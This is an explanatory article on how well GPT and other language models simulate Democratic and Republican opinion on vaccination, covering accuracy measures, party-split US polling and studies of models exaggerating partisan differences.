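# How well GPT and other language models represent views across the political spectrum on polarised topics such as vaccination

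## What it means for a language model to represent a political viewpoint

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which fragment is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and social scientists and polling firms have also begun to use them to estimate what people think. Researchers typically describe someone to the model, say a Republican aged 60 living in the United States, and ask whether that person would agree that vaccines are safe. They then compare the model's answer with survey answers from real people who fit that description.

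Several research groups have found that models do this less accurately for Republicans than for Democrats. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, a report from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, describes AI-generated surveys as especially error-prone for Republicans and for Black adults. The accuracy gap is the difference between a model's error for one party's supporters and its error for the other's. The partisan gap is the difference between Democrats' and Republicans' own answers to the same question. Researchers disagree about whether a wide partisan gap on a topic makes the accuracy gap wider. Vaccination is a useful case because Americans' attitudes to it now differ by party, while the scientific evidence strongly supports one side.

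### Three tasks that share a name

Some of the confusion here comes from the word "represent", which people use for at least three different jobs.

An own-voice answer is what a model says when someone asks it a political question without telling it to speak for anyone. To collect such answers, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, drew on 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys and put them to nine models with no further context. They did not just note which option a model picked. They read off the probability it assigned to each lettered option as the next piece of text, and treated those probabilities as the model's spread of opinion. ("Opinion" is shorthand. Santurkar and colleagues do not think that models hold views of their own.)

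A role-played answer is the answer a model gives when told to respond as a described person or group, or to predict how they would respond. Changing a model's answers this way is called steering. Santurkar and colleagues steered models by placing an already answered survey question about party before the real one, by adding a line of biography, or by instructing the model to pretend to be, for example, a Democrat. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, used fuller profiles, which gave the sex, age, education, income, religion and party of 340 real respondents to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. They prompted for each respondent's answer separately. A set of such answers, one per described respondent, is called a simulated sample, or silicon sample.

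The remaining task is to write the best case for a position, and a percentage can't measure how well a model does this. The natural test is whether people who hold the position would recognise the argument as their own, and whether it is as good as the one their better advocates make.

One model might do all three with the statement "Vaccines are safe". In its own voice it might strongly agree, which fits the medical evidence. Told to answer as the 60-year-old Republican, it might disagree, which is probably a bad guess, since only 4% of Huang and Lee's respondents, across all parties, disagreed at all. Asked for the best case for doubting the statement, it might write a good page, which a sceptic might endorse, about rare side effects and health agencies that overstated their certainty during the pandemic. A model could also get the share of doubtful Republicans exactly right and still give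 a weak, distorted account of why they doubt.

If a model leans Democratic when answering in its own voice, that is not, by itself, evidence that it misjudges Republicans. Many Democratic pollsters predict Republican voters well. The lean may affect the model's role-played answers, but researchers would have to examine those answers to show it.

Researchers in "pluralistic alignment", the attempt to build models that serve people who disagree, make similar distinctions. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes steerable pluralism, where a model faithfully takes on a given perspective, from distributional pluralism, where its answers match the proportions found in a given population. When the perspective or population is that of a political party, both amount to role-played answers. The paper also describes Overton pluralism, where a single reply lays out the whole range of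 reasonable answers. Of the three, this is the most similar to writing the best case for a view, but the similarity is limited because a reply can mention every side without arguing any of them well.

A later survey of the field, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), makes a point that is important for partisan questions. If a model changes its answer when the prompt includes the word "Republican", this shows only that the label has an effect. Finding out whether the new answer resembles what Republicans think requires data from Republicans.

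### Getting a person right and getting a group right

Role-played answers can be accurate in two ways. A model can predict what each person said, or it can reproduce the group's distribution of answers (the share who strongly agree, the share who agree and so on) without matching any particular person.

An invented example shows the difference. Five Republicans respond to "Vaccines are safe" on the scale in Huang and Lee's data, which runs from 1 (strongly agree) through 3 (neither agree nor disagree) to 5 (strongly disagree). Three models, also invented, predict their responses.

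| | Real answer | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Bill | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Carol | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Dan | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Earl | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Mean absolute error** | | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| **Wasserstein distance** | | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| **Proportionate reduction in error** | | 0.33 | −0.67 | 0 |

Mean absolute error is the average distance, in answer categories, between predicted and real answers:

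$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\text{predicted}_i - \text{real}_i|$$

Model A is right about Ann, Bill and Dan, one category out for Carol and two out for Earl. Its errors total three categories over five people, so its mean absolute error is 0.6. An error of zero is unrealistic on real data, because a few facts about a person don't determine their view of vaccines. Huang and Lee fitted an ordinary statistical regression to the same six facts that they gave the models, and its mean absolute error on this statement was 0.70.

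Wasserstein distance compares the two distributions and takes no account of who gave which answer. It measures how far, and how much of, one distribution one must move to match the other, and for that reason some researchers call it earth mover's distance. Model A predicted one 1, two 2s and two 3s. The real answers were one 1, two 2s, one 3 and one 4. Shifting a single person, a fifth of the total, up by one category makes the two match, so the distance is 1/5 × 1 = 0.2. For answers on an evenly spaced scale there is a general formula, in which $F(k)$ is the share of people who answered $k$ or lower:

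$$W = \sum_{k} |F_{\text{predicted}}(k) - F_{\text{real}}(k)|$$

Santurkar and colleagues chose this measure because survey answers are ordered. If everyone in a group answered "a great deal", a model that predicted "a fair amount" would be closer than one that predicted "not at all", but some common measures of difference would score the two the same.

Proportionate reduction in error asks whether a model beats a very lazy rival, one that always guesses the majority answer. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, define it as

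$$\text{PRE} = \frac{E_1 - E_2}{E_1}$$

where $E_1$ is the number of wrong guesses the lazy rival makes and $E_2$ the number the model makes. The most common answer among the five Republicans is 2. Guessing it every time gets three people wrong, while Model A gets two wrong, so its score is (3 − 2)/3, or 0.33. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than the lazy guess, and a negative score means worse. To give a sense of scale, the three GPT models that Shor and colleagues tested on 30 policy questions each scored about 0.3.

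Model B predicts the real set of answers but assigns them to the wrong people, so its Wasserstein distance is zero even though it got every person wrong. It could be useful to a pollster who only wants the percentages, but not to anyone who wants to know which Republicans have doubts. Model C predicts the same answer for everybody. Its mean absolute error is not too bad, but its predictions lose the within-group spread, which is how much the members of a group differ among themselves.

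Averaging over a large simulated sample cancels out random errors, but not errors that consistently go in one direction. Shor and colleagues note that some proponents of simulated samples cite this cancelling to argue that individual errors hardly matter. But if a model shifts every simulated Republican's answer one category towards disagreement, the Republican average will be off by one category whether the sample has ten Republicans or ten thousand.

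The choice of measure can also create an accuracy gap between parties. Suppose 90% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans agree with a statement, and a model answers "agree" for everyone. Its accuracy is 90% for Democrats and 60% for Republicans, entirely because Republicans are more divided on the statement. Its proportionate reduction in error, calculated within each party, is zero for both, because it does no better than guessing each party's majority answer. The lower accuracy for Republicans is therefore not evidence that the model represents their views less well.

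How researchers obtain a group's distribution of answers from a model affects comparisons between studies. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) compares two methods on a single model. In the first, the researchers asked the model twenty times to answer as a member of a group, such as white conservative women, and counted the replies. In the second, they asked it what percentage of the group would choose each option, which usually came closer to the real figures. A model can therefore hold fairly good information about a group and still produce a poor simulated sample of it.

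The two papers also report the distance on different scales. Santurkar and colleagues divide the Wasserstein distance by its largest possible value and subtract the result from 1, so higher is better. Model A's 0.2 would become 1 − 0.2/4, or 0.95. Huang and Lee report the distance itself, so lower is better.

The survey data used to measure human views also have limits. A survey estimates a population's views from a sample and records one answer per person at one moment. Someone who ticks "neither agree nor disagree" about vaccine safety may hold a middling view or no view at all, as Huang and Lee point out, and the data don't show which.

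### How a GPT model is made

GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer", and a transformer is a type of neural network. Its developer first runs an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet, through the network and adjusts the network's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment. The resulting base model only continues text, so it may follow a survey question with an answer or with more survey questions. The developer then turns it into an assistant by post-training, in which the model learns to imitate example answers written by people and is adjusted towards the kind of replies that raters prefer when they compare them.

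The distinction between base and post-trained models matters for political questions because different people shape each stage of training. Internet users wrote most of the text that base models learn from, while a much smaller number of raters and company staff decide what counts as a good reply in post-training. Santurkar and colleagues tested both kinds of model for this reason.

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) gives a small example of how post-training can change a model's replies. The study put a set of yes-or-no questions to Meta's Llama 2 models before and after post-training, and drew five replies to each question. Each reply from the base model usually took one side, while the assistant's replies usually presented both sides and were more alike. Someone reading one reply would therefore see more viewpoints after post-training, but a researcher using repeated replies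 to represent a divided public would see less variety among them.

"GPT" refers to OpenAI's family of models, and most of those that researchers have tested on these questions are older or smaller than the company's current best. Santurkar and colleagues used models that predate GPT-4, such as text-davinci-003. Gong and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, Shor and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5 mini, and Huang and Lee used GPT-5.4-mini. The "mini" and "nano" versions are cheaper, which matters a lot when a study needs tens of thousands of replies (Gong and colleagues' repeated questioning alone took 33,600). A result for one of these models may not hold for later models or for the full-sized version.

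### Four explanations

Researchers have suggested several reasons why party division might or might not make models worse at representing conservative views. More than one could be true, but they have different implications for which topics should show an accuracy gap.

One explanation is stereotyping: the more sharply the parties divide over a topic, the more a model relies on the party label, exaggerating each side's position and overlooking the people who dissent from it. The opposite view is that polarisation makes models more accurate, because where opinion follows party, a person's party provides most of the information needed to predict their views. A third explanation is that training gives models a general political lean, which would make them less accurate about conservatives even on topics that hardly divide the parties. The last is that models follow scientific consensus and so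 poorly represent people who reject it, who are more often Republicans in the case of vaccines.

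## How American opinion on vaccines divides by party

To represent Republicans or Democrats faithfully on vaccines, a model has to match what they tell pollsters, which varies a great deal with the question. Polarisation is the extent to which supporters of different parties answer the same question differently, and the partisan gap is its simplest measure. Many people also take polarisation to mean that most Democrats say yes and most Republicans say no. However, recent polls show that a wide gap and opposite majorities can each occur without the other.

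Much of the current data comes from three polls. Pew Research Center's *How Do Americans View Childhood Vaccines, Vaccine Research and Policy?* (2025) reports a survey of 5,111 adults in October 2025. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 1,426 adults in January 2026. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation's *One Year In* (2026) covers 2,205 adults in March and April 2026, and the foundation has published some of the poll's results by party. In the table, MMR is the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella, and the CDC is the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main federal public health agency.

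| Question | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The MMR vaccine's benefits outweigh its risks | Pew Research Center | 92% | 78% | 14 |
| Parents should have to vaccinate children who attend school | de Beaumont Foundation | 91% | 65% | 26 |
| Trust the CDC for reliable information on vaccines | KFF | 55% | 43% | 12 |
| Support reducing the childhood vaccine schedule | de Beaumont Foundation | 18% | 65% | 47 |
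| Confident that COVID-19 vaccines are safe for children | KFF | 79% | 28% | 51 |

Most people in both parties support school requirements, even though the gap between the parties is more than twice the gap on the CDC. The CDC gap is only 12 points, but the two majorities are on opposite sides, although only barely, given that each party's figure has a margin of error of six points. Only the last two questions have both a wide gap and opposite majorities.

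Pew's and KFF's results by party are also only roughly comparable, because Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as supporters of that party, while KFF reports independents separately.

### Childhood vaccines and school requirements

Most supporters of both parties think the established childhood vaccines are safe. PBS reported that 96% of Democrats and 85% of Republicans in the Harvard and de Beaumont poll called routine childhood vaccines "very" or "somewhat" safe. KFF found that at least eight in ten people in each party were confident in the MMR and polio vaccines. In October, KFF (2026) again found high confidence in many long-standing vaccines across the parties.

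Republicans look much more doubtful when pollsters ask about strong confidence. Pew found that 80% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans were extremely or very confident that childhood vaccines are effective. 71% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans were as confident that the schedule, meaning the number and timing of the shots, is safe. About as many Republicans, 31%, had low confidence in the schedule's safety, and the remaining third or so were somewhere in between. Among Democrats, 7% had low confidence.

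Republicans are much more divided than Democrats on this question. A single answer for each party could correctly describe the views of 71% of Democrats but fewer than 40% of Republicans.

Gallup, another polling company, asks how important it is for parents to vaccinate their children. In *Perceived Importance of Childhood Vaccines Edges Up*, Brenan (2026) describes attitudes as less favourable than in earlier decades, particularly among Republicans. In *Vaccine Hesitancy Drops, but Remains High Due to GOP Anti-Vaxxers*, Walker (2026) reports that 72% of all adults answered "extremely" or "very" important in October 2026, up from 69% in 2024 but down from 84% in 2019 and 94% in 2001.

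Walker also reports that only 27% of Republicans and Republican leaners gave one of those two answers. This can't be right, because they make up nearly half the public, and the national figure could not reach 72% even if everyone else had given one of those answers. The 27% almost certainly includes only those who answered "extremely important", as 40% of all adults did in 2024, according to Salon (2024). If so, the Republican figure has roughly halved from 52% in 2019, but this doesn't mean that three-quarters of Republicans consider childhood vaccination unimportant.

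Republicans are more divided over school vaccine requirements than over vaccine safety. Pew asked whether healthy children should have to get the MMR vaccine to attend public school, because of the risk to others if they don't. Republican support fell from 79% in 2019 to 57% in 2023 and 52% in 2025, while Democrats' support stayed high and stable. The 2025 American Family Survey, described in KSL's *Do Americans favor mandatory school vaccines?*, found support from 86% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. The de Beaumont Foundation's poll found the highest Republican support of the three, at 65%. Some of that 13-point range comes from wording and timing, and researchers who test a model against only one of these polls could easily mistake such differences for the model's error.

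Republicans and Democrats disagree partly about who should decide vaccine policy. Pew found that 71% of Republicans but 46% of Democrats want parents of young children to have a major role in childhood vaccine policy, while 62% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats want medical scientists to have one. Republicans were also twice as likely as Democrats (45% against 22%) to say that drug companies' interests influence vaccine researchers' findings most of the time. A model that explained Republican opposition to school requirements purely as fear of side effects would leave out much of this concern about parents' role and industry influence.

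### COVID-19 and the other contested vaccines

In a January 2026 poll, KFF asked how confident people were that each of five vaccines is safe for children. For hepatitis B, 85% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans were confident. The figures for flu were 82% and 52%, according to a KFF news release, and those for COVID-19 were 79% and 28%.

Democrats gave similar answers about every vaccine. Among Republicans, at least 80% were confident in the MMR and polio vaccines but only 28% in COVID-19 vaccines, so the gap between the parties varies almost entirely because Republicans' answers do. A model can therefore represent Democrats reasonably well without distinguishing between vaccines, but not Republicans. If it applied the COVID-19 pattern to measles, it would greatly overstate Republicans' scepticism.

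### How the parties moved apart

Americans' views on vaccines used to be only weakly linked to party. In 2019, 79% of Republicans supported the school MMR requirement, compared with 82% of all adults. According to Salon, 6% of Republicans told Gallup in 2001 that vaccines are more dangerous than the diseases they prevent, and 12% said so in 2019. By 2024 the share was 31%, compared with 5% of Democrats.

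Democrats already viewed vaccines somewhat more favourably than Republicans before the pandemic had taken hold. In *COVID-19 and vaccine hesitancy*, Fridman, Gershon and Gneezy (2021) surveyed 1,018 Americans every month from March to August 2020, recruiting them through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The first round came before any state had ordered its residents to stay at home. Ten questions about vaccination in general produced a score from 1 to 7, with higher scores more favourable. Democrats averaged 5.83 and Republicans 5.17, both well above the midpoint of 4. The gap was already wider in attitudes to a future COVID-19 vaccine, which averaged 5.39 and 4.57, while intentions to get a flu shot averaged 4.84 and 4.35.

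The two parties' general scores also overlapped a lot. The standard deviations were 1.15 for Democrats and 1.31 for Republicans, about twice the difference between the averages. If the scores had followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen Republican would have been more favourable to vaccines than a randomly chosen Democrat about 35% of the time.

Over the following months, Republicans' scores fell on all three measures by around a tenth of a point per round. Democrats' scores held steady, apart from a smaller fall in their general attitude. This divergence began months before anyone could get a COVID-19 vaccine. Party explained more of the change than education, income, race or sex did. The participants were fairly young and disproportionately white, and 62% were Democrats, so their average scores may not hold for the whole country. The divergence is more convincing because Fridman and colleagues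 followed the same people over time.

Once COVID-19 vaccines arrived, Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to take one, though most Republicans had done so by September 2021. Lim and Moon (2023), in *Political Ideology and Trust in Government to Ensure Vaccine Safety*, cite two polls from that month. KFF found that 90% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans had taken a vaccine, and Gallup found 92% and 56%. In Gallup's poll, 23% of Republicans said they were determined never to get one.

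Democrats and Republicans kept moving apart on the older vaccines after the emergency had passed, as Republican support for school requirements fell between 2023 and 2025. The gap is no narrower in the latest Gallup figures that Walker reports, in which 93% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans rejected the claim that vaccines are more dangerous than the diseases they prevent.

### Trust in health agencies since 2025

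In 2020, 90% of Republicans trusted the CDC on the coronavirus, according to a KFF news release. By 2023, about four in ten Republicans trusted it on vaccines, compared with 88% of Democrats. Most of the decline in trust since then has been among Democrats.

The main reason is probably the change in federal policy under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary in Donald Trump's second administration. KFF's *Midterm Election Update* (2026) describes a shift towards fewer routine childhood vaccinations and more scepticism about the safety and effectiveness of some vaccines. Changes the CDC announced in January 2026, together with earlier ones, cut the number of diseases targeted by routine childhood vaccination from 17 to 11. Later that year, Trump issued an executive order calling for splitting the MMR vaccine into three separate shots.

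Among people who had heard about the new schedule, 83% of Democrats told KFF it would harm children's health, while 47% of Republicans expected a benefit and 23% expected harm. Democrats' trust in the CDC on vaccines fell from 64% in September 2025 to 55% in January 2026, while Republicans' trust stayed at about 43%. The partisan gap in trust has shrunk from well over 40 points in 2023 to 12, but the parties still disagree about vaccines.

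Other polls from the same few months differ on which party trusts the CDC more. OrthoAtlanta's *Trust In CDC Plummets Under Trump Administration, New Poll Shows* reports that in the Harvard and de Beaumont poll, trust in the agency's health recommendations fell from 92% to 34% among Democrats in a year and rose from 63% to 67% among Republicans. *Trust in federal government drops when it comes to childhood vaccines*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, covers a poll from early March 2026 in which trust was 66% among Democrats (down from 81%) and 63% among Republicans (down from 69%). Across the three polls, Democrats' trust ranges from 12 points above Republicans' to 33 points below.

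Wording probably explains much of this. A Republican could accept the CDC's current recommendations and still doubt the information it has published about vaccines over the years. In all three polls, Democrats' trust has dropped sharply and Republicans' has moved much less. A model that learned from older text, in which Democrats were the people who trusted the CDC, could well be wrong if it predicts that a Democrat answering in 2026 trusts the agency.

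In Lim and Moon's own analysis of 473 Americans surveyed in 2021, conservatives had less faith than others in the government's ability to ensure that vaccines are safe, but the difference was smaller among conservatives who trusted the government more in general. Views about vaccines may partly reflect views about whoever is in charge of them, which may help explain why trust can change so quickly.

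### Disagreement inside each party

People who doubt vaccines are more often unsure than convinced. In May 2026, KFF (2026) asked 2,480 adults about four false claims, including that MMR vaccines have been proven to cause autism and that COVID-19 vaccines have killed more people than the virus. Only 8% thought all four were probably or definitely true. Another 31% were in what KFF calls the "mixed middle", meaning they believed some claims, rejected others, and answered "probably" rather than "definitely" at least half the time. This group included 44% of Republicans, 31% of independents and 18% of Democrats.

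Even the most committed Republicans are split. In KFF's *MAGA and MAHA Parents Are More Likely Than Others To Think*, 49% of Republican parents who support Trump's MAGA movement said the CDC had been recommending too many childhood vaccines. Among all Republican parents, about as many said the number was right. The 30% in YouGov's *30% of Republicans say American children get too many vaccines* (2026) is from November, whereas 65% of Republicans supported reducing the schedule in the spring. The questions differ, but some Republicans may support the cut because their own side's administration proposed it, rather than because they already thought there were too many shots.

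Many vaccine sceptics are not conservative. In a 2026 survey by Research!America, a group that campaigns for medical research, 65% of independents were confident in vaccine safety, compared with 75% of Republicans and 91% of Democrats. *February 2026* (2026), a nationwide poll of 8,040 adults, found that 18% of people who voted for Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate for president in 2024, reported a moderate amount or a lot of hesitancy about receiving vaccines.

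Confidence in vaccines also varies by race. Pew found high confidence in the effectiveness of childhood vaccines among 54% of Black adults and 58% of Hispanic adults, compared with 66% of White adults, even though Black Americans vote overwhelmingly Democratic. About a fifth of adults had low confidence in the safety of the childhood vaccine schedule, whether they had a four-year degree, some college or no more than a high school education.

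### Ideology and vaccine trust in other countries

The American pattern doesn't hold everywhere. In *What nudges you to take a vaccine?*, Savani, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 42,417 people across the G7 countries in early 2022, asking whether COVID-19 vaccines can be trusted and where respondents placed themselves on a scale from 0 (most left) to 10 (most right). In the United States, those who distrusted the vaccines averaged 6.34 and those who trusted them 5.40, a difference of 0.94. Their figures show a larger difference in Italy, 1.06, although Savani and colleagues describe the American one as the largest of the seven.

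On an eleven-point ideology scale, people who distrusted a vaccine were on average 0.58 points further right in Germany and 0.30 in Canada. In France and Britain the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and in Japan distrustful people were slightly further left. Even in the United States the difference was under one point. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 51-point partisan gap on COVID-19 vaccines for children, because it measures the average ideology of people who distrust a vaccine, while the partisan gap compares the share of each party that has confidence in one. A model that assumed a British or Japanese sceptic was probably right-wing would be applying an American pattern that the data from those countries do not support.

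## The view that polarisation makes models stereotype each party

Republicans disagree with one another so much about vaccines that a model that predicts their views from party alone will often be wrong. Several research groups have found that language models stereotype people in this way, and one might expect the problem to be worst on topics where the parties are furthest apart.

On this view, a model learns from its training text which words tend to appear together. When a topic becomes partisan, much of what people write about it mentions a party, and those who write most about politics tend to have firmer views than ordinary voters. The word "Republican" in a prompt then pulls the model's answer towards the best-known Republican position, while the respondent's age, religion and education make little difference. The same word has less effect on a topic that few people connect with a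 party. Similarly, Shor and colleagues note that models exaggerate how far people's social circles share their politics, and suggest this may be because so much online text discusses polarisation.

There is good evidence that models rely too much on party affiliation and portray each party's supporters as too similar, but much less evidence that they do so more on partisan topics.

### What happens when a model always picks the likeliest answer

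In an invented example, 85% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans call vaccines safe, while 60% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans support a vaccine mandate. A model that uses only party and always gives the party's most likely answer would produce the simulated figures below.

| | Democrats, real | Republicans, real | Real gap (points) | Democrats, simulated | Republicans, simulated | Simulated gap (points) |
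|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines are safe | 85% | 65% | 20 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Support a mandate | 60% | 45% | 15 | 100% | 0% | 100 |

On safety, the model leaves out the sceptics in both parties, so the partisan gap disappears. On the mandate, it portrays every Democrat as a supporter and every Republican as an opponent, which turns a 15-point gap into a 100-point one. Giving everyone their party's majority view can therefore hide a disagreement between the parties if the two majorities are on the same side, or greatly exaggerate it if they are not.

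If a model uses only a person's party, it will be right about the most people by guessing that party's majority answer. But the total of those guesses is misleading if a researcher treats it as a poll.

For a yes-or-no question, this model's error for a party is the share of the party that holds the minority view:

$$\text{error} = \min(p,\ 1-p)$$

where $p$ is the share who say yes. That comes to 15 points for Democrats and 35 for Republicans on safety, and 40 and 45 on the mandate. The error depends on how divided each party is internally, and the distance between the parties doesn't enter into it. If 95% of Democrats and 5% of Republicans agreed with a statement, the model would be only five points out for each party, despite a partisan gap of 90 points. It does worst where a party has a majority view but plenty of dissenters, which is a fair description of Republican opinion on school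 vaccine requirements.

Ordinary statistical methods can go wrong in the same way. In *Ideology and Policy Preferences in Synthetic Data*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write and run a regression on a survey of 2,000 South Koreans, predicting each person's answer from facts such as age, gender, income and political ideology. In the survey, 78% of moderates thought that recent minimum wage rises had raised prices, but the regression predicted that answer for 99% of them.

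### Typical answers and distinctive answers

A stereotype of a group doesn't have to be what most of its members think. It can also be whatever sets them apart from other people. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, borrow a measure of this from research on human judgement. They call an answer representative of a group if its members give that answer more often than a comparison group does:

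$$R = \frac{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{Republican})}{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{Democrat})}$$

In Pew's 2025 poll, 31% of Republicans and 7% of Democrats had low confidence in the safety of the childhood vaccine schedule. Republicans were about 4.4 times as likely as Democrats to report low confidence, which makes it highly representative of Republicans even though fewer than a third of them report it. People tend to overestimate how common such traits are. Jeoung and colleagues give the example of red hair, which only about 10% of people of Irish descent have.

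A model that gave every Republican the majority's answer on whether vaccines are safe would make Republicans seem too trusting, while one that gave them the answer that most distinguishes them from Democrats would make them seem too sceptical. The results on vaccine safety look more like the second mistake, since the model that erred furthest towards scepticism in Huang and Lee's tests also had the widest accuracy gap.

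Jeoung and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on ten questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey. Most of the questions used a seven-point scale, such as one from government health insurance (1) to private insurance (7). The researchers asked each model to place the Democratic and Republican parties on the scale, then compared the results with where each party's supporters had placed themselves. Their formula for exaggeration can be rearranged as

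$$\text{predicted}_R = \text{real}_R + \gamma\,(\text{real}_R - \text{real}_D)$$

so $\gamma$ (gamma) expresses the exaggeration as a fraction of the real partisan gap. If Democrats average 3 and Republicans 5, a $\gamma$ of 0.5 puts Republicans at 6. When survey respondents guessed where the parties stood, their $\gamma$ averaged 0.44. The models' averages ran from 0.59 for Llama 3 8B to 1.66 for GPT-3.5 and Gemini, with GPT-4 at 0.89.

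This formula is probably the neatest way to state the case that polarisation makes models' errors worse. If $\gamma$ is the same for every topic, the error grows in proportion to the partisan gap. A model with a $\gamma$ of 0.5 would be off by 0.1 points where the gap is 0.2, and by 1 point where the gap is 2. But the formula only assumes this relationship, and $\gamma$ varied widely in the data, with a standard deviation of 0.71 for GPT-4 and 2.19 for Llama 3 8B.

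The comparison is also mismatched, because the models placed the parties while the survey respondents placed themselves, and a party's leaders and platform may well be further from the centre than its voters. The same mismatch applied to the people who guessed the parties' positions, but on average they exaggerated less than any of the six models.

### How heavily models rely on party

Bang, Kim and Min (2026) ran the most recent test, in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*. They gave three models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents to American surveys, and asked about subjects including climate policy, taxes, abortion and veterans' care. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the simulated answers as in the real ones. When they compared two samples of real people in the same way,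 the ratio was never above 1.2, so chance can't account for the difference.

Party can explain too much either because the parties are too far apart or because each party's supporters are too alike. For two parties of equal size, the share of variation that party explains is

$$R^2 = \frac{(g/2)^2}{(g/2)^2 + s^2}$$

where $g$ is the gap between the parties' average answers and $s$ is the standard deviation within each party, a common measure of within-group spread. Take invented real figures of $g = 1$ and $s = 1.5$ on a seven-point scale. Party then explains 0.25/2.5, or 10%, of the variation. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol made the gap 2.2 times too wide and cut the spread to 41% of its real size. Applied to the invented figures, those two distortions raise the share that party explains to about 77%. The wider gap alone would have raised it to 36%, and the narrower spread alone to 40%.

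The simulated answers were also too consistent across issues. Correlations between opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strong as among real people. Political scientists have long argued that most people form their opinions issue by issue and that only the politically engaged consistently hold the views their party label would suggest, but the models gave such views to nearly everyone they simulated.

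GPT-6.1-Sol was the most extreme of the three models on all these measures, so the problem doesn't seem to be shrinking in newer models. However, GPT-6.1-Sol gave all of a respondent's answers in one reply, while the other two models answered each question separately, and this may have made its answers more consistent. Bang and colleagues also tested it on only one survey, of people recruited through Mechanical Turk.

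Shor and colleagues' working paper, dated January 2026, reaches a similar conclusion with far more respondents. They took 30 policy questions, on topics such as guns, immigration, health care and abortion, from the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of over 17,000 Americans. Each model predicted the respondents' individual answers. The researchers then fitted regressions to the real and predicted answers to compare how much weight each personal characteristic carried. They found that the models relied heavily on party, and found much less evidence that the models used any other characteristic accurately. The numbers may change, because the paper is an unfinished draft with empty sections, asterisks in place of citations, and an abstract that mentions 18 models while one of the tables lists 31.

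According to the draft, models relied on party across all 30 questions. This supports the charge of stereotyping but is little evidence that polarisation causes it. Shor and colleagues chose questions that vary in how much they divide the public, but the draft doesn't show that models relied on party more for the more divisive questions.

### Whether exaggeration is worse on partisan topics

To compare politicised and less politicised topics, Lee and colleagues ran the regression and also had GPT-4o answer ten questions on labour policy as 3,500 simulated Koreans of varying age, gender, education and ideology. Among real Koreans, surveyed in March 2024, liberals and conservatives differed by 29.5 points on whether minimum wage rises had reduced employment. They differed by only 2.8 points on whether the country needs a later retirement age to cope with an ageing population.

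| Ideology | Minimum wage rises reduced employment: real | Simulated | Later retirement age is necessary: real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very liberal | 45.2% | 0% | 78.6% | 99.7% |
| Somewhat liberal | 47.5% | 28.1% | 77.7% | 97.7% |
| Moderate | 62.3% | 95.3% | 78.5% | 85.0% |
| Somewhat conservative | 75.4% | 100% | 73.4% | 8.1% |
| Very conservative | 87.8% | 100% | 87.8% | 0.1% |

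On the minimum wage, GPT-4o exaggerated a real difference, making the very liberal unanimous on one side and the conservatives unanimous on the other. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model exaggerates ideological differences more on contentious issues. Their retirement figures don't fit this, because GPT-4o produced a gap of nearly 100 points between ideological groups on a question where most Koreans agree. Nearly three-quarters or more of every ideological group supported a later retirement age, with the highest support among the very conservative, but almost none of the simulated very conservative respondents supported it.

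The model also exaggerated the gap between liberals and conservatives on the two other less divisive questions for which Lee and colleagues give detailed results. On easing the rules on dismissing workers, for example, the very liberal and the very conservative differed by 8.5 points in the survey, but their simulated versions differed by 98.6. Only 42 people in the survey called themselves very liberal and 49 very conservative, so the real figures for those groups are rough. But the simulated gap was also too wide between the "somewhat" liberal and "somewhat" conservative groups, which had about 400 people each. It was 44 points too wide on employment and 85 points too wide on retirement.

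Lee and colleagues' conclusion holds up better for the population as a whole. More than half of the respondents were moderates, and GPT-4o's errors for moderates were usually larger on the minimum wage. It estimated that 81% of them thought the rises had increased incomes, but the actual figure was 34%. Weighted by group size, the average error is about 30 points on the three minimum wage questions and 22 on the three less divisive ones.

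GPT-4o seems to have applied a general idea of what liberals and conservatives think about work and business, whether or not Koreans divide along those lines. Lee and colleagues suspect that the idea is largely American. It doesn't appear to come from the Korean data, because the regression that GPT-4o ran on the survey predicted that 94% of very conservative people would support a later retirement age. If so, the stereotype depends on how partisan a topic sounds in the training text, which may be quite different from how much it divides the people being modelled. A model could then treat the measles vaccine as partisan because so much has been written about partisanship and COVID-19 vaccines.

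Other research suggests that the topic matters, but does not show that partisan topics are the worst. *CoMPosT* (2023) presents a method for measuring caricature in simulated text, including how far a simulation exaggerates the traits of the person it portrays. When the researchers swapped topics between simulated online forums and simulated interviews, the pattern of exaggeration scores stayed similar. They attribute the pattern to the topics and not just to the setting.

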